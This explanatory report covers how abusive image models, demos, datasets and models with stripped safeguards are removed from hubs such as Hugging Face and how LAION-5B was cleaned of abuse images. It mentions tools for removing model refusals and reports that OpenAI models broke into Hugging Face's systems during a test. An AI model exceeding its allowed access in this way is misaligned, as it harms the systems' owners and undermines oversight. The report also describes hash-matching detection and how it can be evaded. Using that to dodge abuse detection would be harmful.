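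In July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 5,000 of the copies, many with names like "Test model", so nobody browsing the hub could tell whom they imitated. The archivists ran a separate website that matched the old names to the new locations.

This website relied partly on file hashes, which Civitai had used to identify its models. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the hashes, and the 404 Media reporter used their data to trace the copies. Hugging Face could have found the copies on its own servers in much the same way, and faster, despite their nondescript names. The archivists could alter each file slightly to change its hash, but they would then have to rebuild their index and could no longer use the original hash to show that a copy was genuine.

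The 5,000 copies were about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, which suggests the ban made most of these models harder to get. The share that survived was probably higher, because the reporter counted copies on only one hub, left out private copies, and people were still uploading more. A deleted model is also easy to replace. Making a new one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

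#### Hugging Face's partial removals

Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media's questions. More than a week after that article, Transformer found the copies still online, including a model made to produce sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. It sent Hugging Face the address of every model it had reviewed. On July 24, Transformer reported that Hugging Face had removed some but not all of them, and that the people who had uploaded most of the files still had their accounts.

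Nearly a year later, the model of the actress was gone. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still appeared to have accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. One user was hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of people in and around politics, including members of Congress and a senior judge. The file names showed that the tools were for use with a pornographic image generator, so staff could have identified their purpose without guessing or running them.

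Removing only reported files makes sense when the uploader has made an honest mistake. It works poorly against someone with hundreds of similar files, because victims and journalists have to find and report each one. When one account has uploaded many files from a known archive of banned models, the hub should check everything else that account has published. Hugging Face's rules already allow it to suspend the account.

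### Testing the demos

Hugging Face has far more control over demos, which it calls Spaces, than over files that people download. Many Spaces run on its own machines, so disabling one immediately stops people from using that copy.

Bouchaud and Semenzin tested how well Hugging Face used this control. On June 25, 2026, they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They then had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video, nearly 500 according to Hassan's letter, and look for any check on prompts, uploads or outputs. Only 3%, or about 15 at most, had code to check the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded image.

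Missing safeguards would matter less if the models behind the Spaces refused abusive requests, but seven of the nine models that powered the top image-editing Spaces complied when the researchers prompted them to undress a woman in a picture. The woman was computer-generated, and the prompts made no attempt to trick the models.

In the last part of the study, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces never made an image and always returned an error message. In one week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages.

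| What people asked for | Share | Approximate number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anything sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| Undressing or sexualizing a person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| A minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| A recognizable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

The numbers in the last column are approximate because they come from applying the percentages in turn. Another language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the requests to undress or sexualize someone, 95% concerned women.

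Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual tools. That holds for a comparison with Spaces that do, but the figure may be too high for ordinary image editing. Almost any commercial service can remove a background, so people have more reason to try an unfamiliar Space when those services refuse their requests. The researchers recorded no account details, so they don't know whether the 1,081 requests came from a thousand people or from a much smaller group that reworded its prompts after each error. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. These limits don't weaken the finding that people regularly try to use these tools for abuse, including abuse of children.

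#### Whether a hub can check its demos

After the report, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan relayed both statements in her letter and asked the company whether it had ever tried such filtering or scanning.

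The company's argument has some merit. Users can write the code for their Spaces however they like, so no single filter will fit them all. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) responds with a system that tests Spaces from outside. The system submits a picture and a request, then checks whether the resulting image is sexual and whether the face still matches the original. The face check matters because a sexual image of no particular person may be legitimate. The paper found that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a software framework that lets other programs send requests in a standard way.

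The system found several Spaces that could digitally undress people. It misses images that sexualize someone who stays dressed, and images of celebrities made from a typed name without a photograph. Someone also has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match.

The two sides are mostly discussing different kinds of checks. Hugging Face was describing a filter on every request, whereas Bouchaud and Faddoul tested each tool a few times. Occasional tests can't catch every abusive image, but they can identify tools that will undress anyone on request. The hub can then disable those tools or ask their owners to add safeguards. Hugging Face could reasonably start with the Spaces it ranks highest, because those get the most visitors.

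### The dispute over models without safeguards

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags showing that their safeguards against dangerous requests had been removed, according to the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

*The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, by the security company ThreatDown, reported a similar count of more than 6,000 such models, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Uploaders added 75 in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, the highest monthly figure. The downloads average at most about 3,700 per model, and automated systems probably made many of them. Both counts depend on uploaders' labels, so they miss models whose uploaders don't say they removed the safeguards.

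Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed for breaking into computers or generating malicious code. It is much less clear whether a general-purpose model breaks that rule just because it no longer refuses anything. In early October 2026, the hub removed a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker reported that the same uploader still had other models without safeguards on the site, and that other people were also offering models for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed the GLM-5.3 version.

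The removed model's name may have made the case easy. If so, uploaders will learn from the decision to choose vaguer names. A version called "unrestricted" could have the same abilities as one advertised for hacking, yet a rule based mainly on advertising would treat them differently. Acting on the advertising still makes some sense, because it attracts would-be attackers who may not know which model to choose, but it doesn't address what the model can do.

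#### The case for removal

Open-weight models are becoming more capable. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could develop working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, warned that open-weight models were nearly as good as the best hosted ones and that anybody could now get these abilities "with no guardrails".

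A skilled criminal can remove a model's safeguards without help from a hub. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted this but saw a difference between one criminal removing them and a popular site offering the modified model to everyone. Tse and colleagues drew much the same distinction.

#### The case for keeping them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the Heretic software for removing refusals, calls such a model an "answering machine" and says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has surveyed the people behind the 22 million downloads. But Woodward agreed that security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate flaws, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Transformer article. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games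 technology, thought the benefits were too small to justify the risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that had gone wrong. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff needed an AI model to read more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. Running it on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

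The incident is good evidence that defenders need capable models they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence that they need models without safeguards, because GLM-5.2 was an ordinary release and evidently worked. A defender whose open-weight model also refused would have a better argument for an unrestricted version. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

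Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, said he was torn. He wants researchers to look for a middle way between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions. For a hub, gating looks like the natural compromise, since security companies could apply for access and casual visitors could not simply download the file. A useful gate would need the hub or another independent organization to check applicants. One of the GLM-5.3 versions still on Hugging Face already requires users to accept conditions, but the person who removed the safeguards controls that gate.

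### How much a host's decision can achieve

Tse and colleagues regard the sites that distribute models as one of the main remaining means of control after release. These cases mostly support that view, though how much control a site has depends heavily on the kind of upload. Hugging Face can completely shut down an abusive Space running on its own machines, but a downloadable model may reappear on another site within hours. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, described the argument that laws against "nudify" apps will not address the underlying problem if the tools behind them stay available on a hub.

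Removal is worthwhile even when it drives people to another site, because they lose the search tools, recommendations and free computing that made the first one convenient. The Civitai archivists had to build their own index because their files were nearly impossible to find on Hugging Face without it. A hub that blocks known hashes and closes the accounts of mass re-uploaders makes such archiving even harder. However, a very small site may ignore complaints that Hugging Face would have answered, and the original hub's staff can no longer track what happens to the model.

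Hubs are most likely to remove a model wrongly when the rule concerns what the model could do. Reviewers are unlikely to misjudge a file named for a real woman and a sexual act. But a language model without safeguards might belong to a criminal or to a security team, and deleting it may break the team's software, as Runway's deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5 broke other people's. Reviewing these models by hand is more practical than the size of the hub suggests. If each took half an hour, one person could review all 6,500 in about 20 months, and three people could keep up with 822 new ones a month. Nobody could review all 2.9 million models on the hub this way, so staff would still need tags, reports and automated tests to choose which ones to review.

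Money for this work should soon be easier to find. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to *'The planets aligned'* (Hale, 2026). The sale would also give one very large company the final say over what the best-known model hub carries, making it more important that uploaders have a proper way to appeal decisions they think are mistaken.

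## Withdrawing, cleaning and reissuing a dataset

Datasets are easier to repair than models, because the developer can take out the bad entries and publish the rest. LAION, a German nonprofit, withdrew its image dataset LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found links in it to child sexual abuse material. It spent eight months cleaning the dataset and then published a replacement. The replacement protects people who download it, but LAION cannot make anyone delete the old version, and earlier withdrawals suggest that many people keep it.

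### What a copy of LAION-5B contains

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption, and does not include the images themselves. LAION took the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used the short descriptions that websites attach to their images as captions. It then discarded about 90% of the pairs using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Each entry also gives the image's dimensions and a program's estimate of how likely the image is to be unsafe for work.

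LAION-5B is a list of links to images, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the images first. LAION can publish a corrected list, but removing a link from the list does not delete the copies people have already downloaded, and neither does removing the image from its original website.

Two people with LAION-5B may have different images, depending on when they downloaded them from its links. About 30% of the links that the Stanford researcher David Thiel checked in 2023 no longer worked. Somebody who had saved the images a year earlier could have many that Thiel was unable to examine.

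The law may also treat links and images differently. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) reports that possessing images of child sexual abuse is a federal crime in the United States, but that it is unclear how the law treats a list of links to them. Even for the images, Thiel said that nobody was quite sure how laws written for deliberate collectors apply to a laboratory with a thousand illegal images among almost 6 billion.

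### How Stanford found the abuse images

Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services. He began the work in September 2023 after Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told him about a suspicious caption in LAION-5B. The results appeared in December in Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

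American researchers have no general exemption from the law against viewing abuse images, so Thiel needed methods of identifying them without looking at the pictures.

#### Exact and perceptual hashes

Child-protection organizations keep databases of hashes of known abuse images. Some are exact hashes, like those used to find copies of model weights, and they no longer match if someone crops an image or saves it again at lower quality.

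A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so it can still match a slightly altered copy. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 gray squares and records whether each square is brighter or darker than the average, giving a code of 64 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture might change two or three of them, while two unrelated pictures usually differ in about half. A program counts the differences between two codes and reports a match if there are few enough. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures.

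PhotoDNA, the Microsoft service that Thiel used, uses a more elaborate perceptual hash. He sent it links, and Microsoft's computers fetched the images and compared them with known ones. Thiel said in an interview that the service accepted five requests a second by default (Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, 2023). Checking all 5.85 billion links at that rate would have taken about 37 years, so he had to choose which ones to send.

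#### Combining the methods

Thiel's first sample produced no matches. He then selected entries by their captions and by LAION's estimates of which images were unsafe, and PhotoDNA matched some of them. He combined PhotoDNA with three other methods.

| Method | How it worked | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Compared the images at selected links with known abuse images, allowing for small changes | The image had to be online and already in the database |
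| Nearest neighbors | Used confirmed images to find entries with similar content, which then went to PhotoDNA | Similar content may be harmless |
| Classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit | Estimated how likely it was that an image showed abuse, even if nobody had reported it before | It makes mistakes, so a person has to check |
| Exact hashes from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | Compared known images with hashes already in LAION's data | Any change to the file prevents a match |

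Thiel passed suspicious links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can legally view the images. They removed false matches and sorted the rest by type of abuse. Removing false matches also improved the search for similar images, because searching from a harmless photo that PhotoDNA had flagged by mistake would have returned more harmless photos.

The study found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. Nobody outside the study had confirmed the other 2,218, but they may also have been abuse images.

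#### Why the true number was probably higher

Thiel called his result a significant undercount. The hash databases were incomplete, some images had disappeared from the web, and he did not have LAION's original copies. He had also relied partly on LAION's estimates of which images were unsafe, and those estimates were sometimes wrong.

If 30% of links were dead, and those were as likely as the others to have led to abuse images, the dead links alone would make the full number about 43% higher than the number still online. Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than other pictures, which would make the gap larger. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the full number was two to five times what he had found, but the study had no way to test this guess.

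#### Advice to holders and model makers

Thiel advised people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or work with intermediaries to clean them, according to Fortune (2023). For future datasets, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommended checking images against lists of known abuse material, using a tool such as PhotoDNA or help from a child-protection organization. It also recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards.

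Thiel first hoped to remove the illegal entries and leave the rest of the dataset usable. He told 404 Media that by the time he published, he thought LAION's datasets "kind of just need to be scratched", though some copies might be worth keeping for research.

### LAION's withdrawal and cleanup

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. It also withdrew an older dataset, LAION-400M. In its notice that day, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets offered only links and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release. It urged holders to delete LAION-5B or take their own steps to remove suspected links and images.

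LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint has some merit, because with private notice LAION could have withdrawn the dataset sooner and asked other hosts to remove their copies before the news drew attention to them. But LAION had also been slow to act on an earlier warning. Somebody reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face in August 2022, and a LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and that he had removed it because of its caption.

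The withdrawal made the dataset harder to inspect. Tech Policy Press reported that, within two weeks, several websites had closed the tools that let artists and researchers search LAION's images. The closures made sense because a search tool could lead people to images of abuse, but artists could no longer check whether their work was in the dataset.

#### Matching the entries

LAION worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and Thiel. It did not have to open any links, because it already had hashes of the images. It had computed them in early 2023 so that people who download the images could check that they have the same ones LAION saw. A link might later lead to a different picture, and an attacker could use this to slip bad examples into someone's training data.

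LAION compared these hashes with its partners' lists between February and April 2024.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

When it announced the new version, LAION (2024) gave the total as 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. The three figures add up to 2,861, more than the total, presumably because some links matched more than one list.

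Thiel's short list was far more productive than the two long ones because it came from a search of LAION-5B itself. Without it, LAION would have found at most 1,147 links, about half the number it did find. LAION recommends that other dataset makers get hash lists from child-protection organizations. This is good advice, but judging by LAION's own numbers, comparing exact hashes with those lists can miss a great deal.

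Even Thiel's list of 3,114 hashes produced only 1,714 matches, so at least 1,400 hashes matched nothing. LAION doesn't explain why, but some websites may have resized or recompressed their images between LAION's visit and Thiel's, which would have changed the hashes.

#### LAION's upper bound and Stanford's lower bound

LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners. It said many of the links were probably dead and that its result refuted claims that there were many thousands. Stanford had reported a similar number and called it a significant undercount.

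These statements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different sets of images. LAION's figure covers only links to images that its partners already knew about, and many of those links may be dead. Stanford was estimating the total amount of abuse material in the dataset, including images that no organization had identified.

LAION's bound is also weaker than the organization claims, even for known images. LAION compared only exact hashes, so it would have missed any known image that someone had resized. Perceptual hashing of the whole dataset would have caught more of these, but LAION would have needed the images themselves, and many were no longer online.

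### Cleaning old copies without exposing the links

Publishing a corrected dataset can reveal the harmful entries that were removed. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links and changed nothing else, anyone with the old version could have compared the two and obtained a list of links to child abuse images. Thiel had run into the same problem, because hosts often store datasets in systems that record every change, and the change log would have listed the removed links.

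LAION's solution was to remove many harmless entries at the same time. It published the new dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024, in two versions with about 5.5 billion entries. From the first, called "research", it also removed about 65 million entries that its software rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. From the second, "research-safe", it removed most pornography and other adult content, about 176 million entries in all.

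Anyone who compares the old dataset with the research version will find tens of millions of missing entries, of which about one in 29,000 was on the list of suspected links. This still narrows the search from the full 5.85 billion entries. LAION overstates a little in calling this safe, but it is far safer than an exact list. The extra deletions probably also removed some abuse images that no hash list contained, and LAION lost only about 1% of its data.

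Holders can use the same comparison to clean what they have. They don't need to download billions of images again, or look at any of them:

1. Download the list of entries in Re-LAION-5B.
2. Compare it with the old list and mark every entry that is missing from the new one.
3. Delete the marked entries and the image files saved from those links, without opening them.
4. Do the same for backups and for any smaller datasets made from the old one.

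The third step works only if the holder has kept a record of which file came from which link. A laboratory that shuffled its images into a new collection and threw away the links can't use the comparison. It would have to check the files against hashes instead, and exact hashes would not match any image it had resized. In that case, deleting the whole collection may take less work than cleaning it.

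To get access to Re-LAION-5B, users also have to state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. LAION had no list of LAION-5B users to warn, so it could only post a notice and hope that they read it.

Some researchers have moved to the new version. For example, *Re-LAION-Caption 19M*, a 2025 dataset of 19 million images with rewritten captions, uses images from Re-LAION-5B. Nobody has published a count of how many holders cleaned or deleted their old copies.

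### Children's photographs and other objections

Human Rights Watch (2024) found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION-5B. The pictures were legal, but the children had not agreed to their use. Human Rights Watch warned that training on such photos helps AI models make convincing fakes of any child.

During the cleanup, Human Rights Watch sent 399 links to LAION. LAION said only some of them led to private information, but it removed every matching entry as a precaution.

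This method can't solve the whole problem. LAION could search for abuse images in bulk because child-protection organizations had spent years collecting their hashes. No such database exists for ordinary family photographs, so somebody has to find and report each one, and most parents will never know that their child's photo is in a dataset.

According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), LAION had argued that people could use its search tool to find their own images and ask for their removal. But when someone found their leaked medical records through LAION-5B, a LAION team member replied that the website hosting them was responsible. Removing the records from the website would have stopped new downloads, but LAION could have deleted its link in the meantime.

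Thiel praised LAION's cleanup but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to Newsday. He had also argued for larger changes to the dataset. He thought models made such images partly by combining what they had learned from pornography and from ordinary pictures of children, so a safer dataset might leave out one or the other. The research-safe version partly does this by removing most adult content, but the research version still contains a good deal of both kinds of image.

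Others thought withdrawal was the wrong response to a bad dataset. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit that found pornography and racist stereotypes in LAION-400M, opposed retracting the dataset. It argued that companies keep most datasets of this size secret, so closing one of the few public ones stops researchers from studying problems that the secret ones probably share. Thiel made a related point to Hendrix. He could do his study only because LAION had published its data, and he suspected that closed datasets had similar contents.

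Researchers' need to study a dataset is a good reason to reissue it after cleaning and to let auditors see the original under supervision, but a weak reason to leave known links to child abuse material on a public page. Re-LAION-5B is a reasonable compromise because researchers can again study most of the data.

Cleaning one dataset also leaves related datasets unchanged. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* notes that CommonPool, another collection of web images, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both came from Common Crawl. Stanford had scanned only LAION's data, and Fortune pointed out that other public datasets might contain abuse images too.

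### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

The best evidence on whether holders stop using a withdrawn dataset comes from two collections that their creators took down in 2019, after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace drew attention to them. Microsoft had built MS-Celeb-1M from web pictures of "celebrities", many of whom were private individuals. DukeMTMC contained more than 14 hours of surveillance video of about 2,000 students walking around Duke University, according to *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset*.

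Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), examined what happened next. They listed the derivatives of each dataset, such as cropped or relabeled versions and models trained on the images. For each dataset, they then collected about 1,400 papers that cited it or any of its derivatives, and sampled roughly a fifth. Peng read the sampled papers and recorded which had used the data and which had only mentioned it.

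| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or its derivatives | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Estimated uses in all papers published in 2020 | about 270 | about 365 |

The last row multiplies the sample by five. Some of the papers published in 2020 must have begun before the withdrawals, so not all of their authors ignored a warning. But Peng and colleagues call their counts lower bounds, because they kept finding papers that used derivatives missing from their list. They also looked mainly at published research, so a company that used the data in a product would not have appeared in the table.

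#### Why the derivatives mattered

Most of the continued use was through derivatives. After DukeMTMC was withdrawn, Peng and colleagues could not find the original anywhere, but two derivatives containing its images were still available. One of them, DukeMTMC-ReID, was much more popular than the original had been. It consists of cropped pictures for testing whether software can recognize the same person on different cameras.

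Less than two months after Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M, the original dataset was available on Academic Torrents, a site where researchers share large files. Five derivative datasets containing its images were also available, as were 20 GitHub repositories with models trained on it.

Many people who used those models may not have known about the dataset's terms. Microsoft had allowed only noncommercial research, but 18 of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues originally found had licenses that permitted commercial use. The other three carried Microsoft's restriction. Microsoft had also taken the license off the web along with the dataset, so users could no longer look it up.

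#### How clearly the creators explained themselves

Neither dataset's creators told people who held copies to stop using them. When a journalist asked, Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". The dataset's website was left with only filler text. A creator of DukeMTMC apologized in the student newspaper for breaking the university's research rules, but the dataset's official page just stopped working. Researchers elsewhere could reasonably have assumed that either site had been neglected.

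The creators of a third dataset, Tiny Images, were much clearer when they withdrew it in 2020 because of offensive labels and images. They published a letter explaining why and asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) reports that people continued to share, use and cite it. The paper doesn't say how many, so we can't tell whether the letter reduced use compared with the silent withdrawals.

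Use of a withdrawn dataset may fall with time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a December 2022 search of GitHub found only four machine-learning projects that used MS-Celeb-1M, compared with 21 repositories in the earlier study. The two searches used different methods, which may explain part of the drop. Newer face datasets had probably also replaced it for some purposes, which would reduce use even if no one heeded the withdrawal.

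### NudeNet

In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that it had found abuse images in NudeNet, another research dataset. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Researchers use it to train software that detects nudity, including tools for moderating websites. Unlike LAION-5B, it contains the images themselves, so everyone who downloaded the full dataset received the abuse images.

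Staff used image matching and manual review to find nearly 680 pictures that they knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse material or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the authorities had already identified, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. The staff did not look for images that were new to them, so the total is also a minimum.

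NudeNet had been on Academic Torrents since June 2019. The images were no longer available there after the centre sent a removal notice, but by then people had been able to download them for more than six years.

The centre also found more than 250 academic works that cited the NudeNet dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier or model. The centre does not say how it chose the 50, so these proportions are a rough guide. They suggest that warning only people who downloaded the images would miss a larger group who had just the software.

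These researchers did their work before the problem was public, so none of them had ignored a withdrawal. NudeNet is therefore better evidence of how long a bad dataset can circulate than of whether holders comply with a withdrawal. The images were also discovered largely by luck. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that a developer came across them after they set off Google's automated moderation tools, and that Google banned him.

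His experience shows that companies that store other people's files can provide some enforcement. They can check files against hashes of known abuse images and close the account if they find a match. These checks can find private copies that no dataset developer could. But they work only for known illegal images on services that scan for them, and companies can close an unsuspecting researcher's account as readily as a collector's. Anyone who suspects that a dataset contains such images would do better to contact a child-protection organization than to upload it for checking.

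### What a withdrawal notice should contain

Luccioni and colleagues studied six dataset withdrawals and found that three of the creators had given no explanation on the dataset's page. They proposed a standard procedure for deprecation, in which a developer formally retires a dataset and tells people how to respond. The main element of the procedure is a public report with six parts.

They illustrated it with FaceFeels, a hypothetical dataset of 6 million faces for training software to recognize emotions. Comparing their example with what LAION did shows which parts suit an emergency.

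| Part of the report | FaceFeels | LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The people in the photos had not consented, and scientists disagree about whether faces reveal emotions | A study had found links to suspected abuse images |
| Plan for carrying it out | The lab emails everyone who applied for the data and asks another host to remove its copy | LAION removed the copies it knew of and posted a request to holders |
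| Appeals | Holders have 30 days to ask for continued use, and the lab answers within 15 | LAION described no appeals process |
| Timeline | The lab removes the data 30 days after the announcement | LAION removed it immediately |
| Later access | The lab keeps a copy for approved audits | LAION deleted suspect data and later published a cleaned version |
| Publication check | Approved users attach the access rules to their papers | LAION set no such rule |

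The 30-day delay would have been a bad idea for LAION-5B because it would have kept illegal links online. Luccioni and colleagues allow for this by saying the timeline should depend on how urgent the harm is.

Keeping a copy for auditors makes sense for a dataset like FaceFeels, because researchers may need the original data to work out why a model trained on it behaves badly. If a dataset contains illegal images, the organization would need legal permission to keep them.

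The plan should also name the derivatives. Duke could have said that its withdrawal applied to DukeMTMC-ReID and asked its publishers to add a notice to their pages. That might have had more effect than anything on the original page, since the derivative had more users.

Luccioni and colleagues also want each dataset to have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent reference code like those journals give articles. The DOI would still lead to the withdrawal notice after the data was gone. When they wrote, only about 3% of computer-vision datasets had one. They also propose a central register, run by a large conference or a professional body, where anyone could look up whether a dataset had been withdrawn.

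#### Whether conferences can enforce it

The final part of the proposal would give researchers the strongest incentive to comply. Conferences would require authors to confirm that they had not used withdrawn datasets, and could reject papers that used them. Academic researchers need to publish, so they would have a reason to check whether a dataset had been withdrawn.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tells authors in its ethics guidelines not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticize them. But reviewers have to notice violations. Even Peng and colleagues, who were trying to identify the dataset each paper referred to, could not do so in 42 of 446 cases. A busy reviewer will probably catch a paper that names MS-Celeb-1M but miss one that starts from a model trained on it.

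Conferences have no power over companies that don't publish their work. Luccioni and colleagues suggest that if a company publicly promises to follow the procedure, American regulators could treat breaking that promise as deceptive advertising. This would help only with companies that made the promise, and regulators would still need to find out what data those companies had used.

### The Stack's duty to update

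In 2022, BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, published The Stack, a large collection of source code for training language models. Programmers can check whether their code is in the collection and ask BigCode to remove it. BigCode then leaves the code out of later versions. It tries to deal with the copies it cannot recall through the dataset's terms of use.

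To download The Stack from Hugging Face, users must agree to replace their copy with the newest version that BigCode specifies. BigCode promises to email them when that version changes. Anyone who passes the dataset on must include the same terms and make recipients accept them. Keeping an old copy therefore breaks an agreement, whereas LAION's notice was only a request.

The emails are probably the most useful part. Many people keep old data because they don't know there is a newer version, and an email tells them. The duty also gives a university or company lawyer something definite to cite when a research team would rather not spend time on an update.

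BigCode can refuse future downloads to someone who won't comply, but it can't see what is on their disks. It does not appear to have taken action against anyone for keeping an old version. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found the same weakness in the terms of many face datasets, whose creators restricted how people could use the data but could not enforce these limits once others had copies.

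Strict compliance with the duty would also make some experiments impossible to repeat exactly, because researchers checking a published result need the data that the original team used, and BigCode may have since replaced that version. BigCode could reduce this problem by keeping old versions itself and letting approved researchers run tests on them, so that nobody else needed to keep the deleted code.

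Outsiders can check compliance only when a developer states which version of The Stack it used to train a model. They can then compare that version with the one BigCode required at the time of training. Developers who do not disclose their training data have agreed to the same terms, but outsiders cannot check them this way.

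## Repairing models built on the withdrawn material

LAION's cleanup changed a list of links but not the models that developers had already trained on the old list. During training, each example slightly adjusts the model's weights. The finished weights combine billions of these adjustments, with no record of which example caused which. The developer can't simply subtract one example's contribution, because each adjustment depended on the ones before it.

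Correcting a base model does not change the models already derived from it. A fine-tuned model is usually a complete file of its own, made from the base model's weights as they were when somebody downloaded them, so it may well have any fault those weights had. LoRAs are a partial exception. These small add-ons contain only the changes to the weights, and the user loads them together with a base model, so a LoRA may work with a corrected base that has the same structure.

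There are four main remedies.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected weights under a new version | Whatever fault the developer managed to correct | The repair itself, plus testing by everyone who switches | People who install the new version |
| Retraining on clean data | The influence of the bad data, including traces nobody has noticed | Almost as much as training the first time | People who install the new model |
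| Unlearning | Specific knowledge or abilities, often only on the surface | Far less than retraining | People who install the altered model and don't undo the change |
| Deletion | All further use of the deleted copy | The whole value of the model | Holders who choose to delete it or whom a regulator can identify |

Retraining and unlearning both produce new weights, so how much they help other people depends on how many install the result.

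### Who installs corrected weights

Programs usually load a model from Hugging Face by name and get the newest version. A programmer can instead "pin" the model by specifying a "revision", one exact version from its history, which the program will keep using whatever the developer uploads later. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats the lack of a pinned version as a defect, because the model's behavior can then change without notice. After an incident, however, pinned software won't pick up the repaired version.

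*Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that used pretrained models for their core functions. Only 47 (12%) specified a version. A developer who uploads corrected weights under the old name could therefore reach many projects without anyone editing code. The fix won't reach all of the other 88%, since some programs run offline from a saved copy and others may load a converted copy from someone else's page. An unannounced replacement can also break software that worked well with the old weights, so the developer should explain the change on the model's page.

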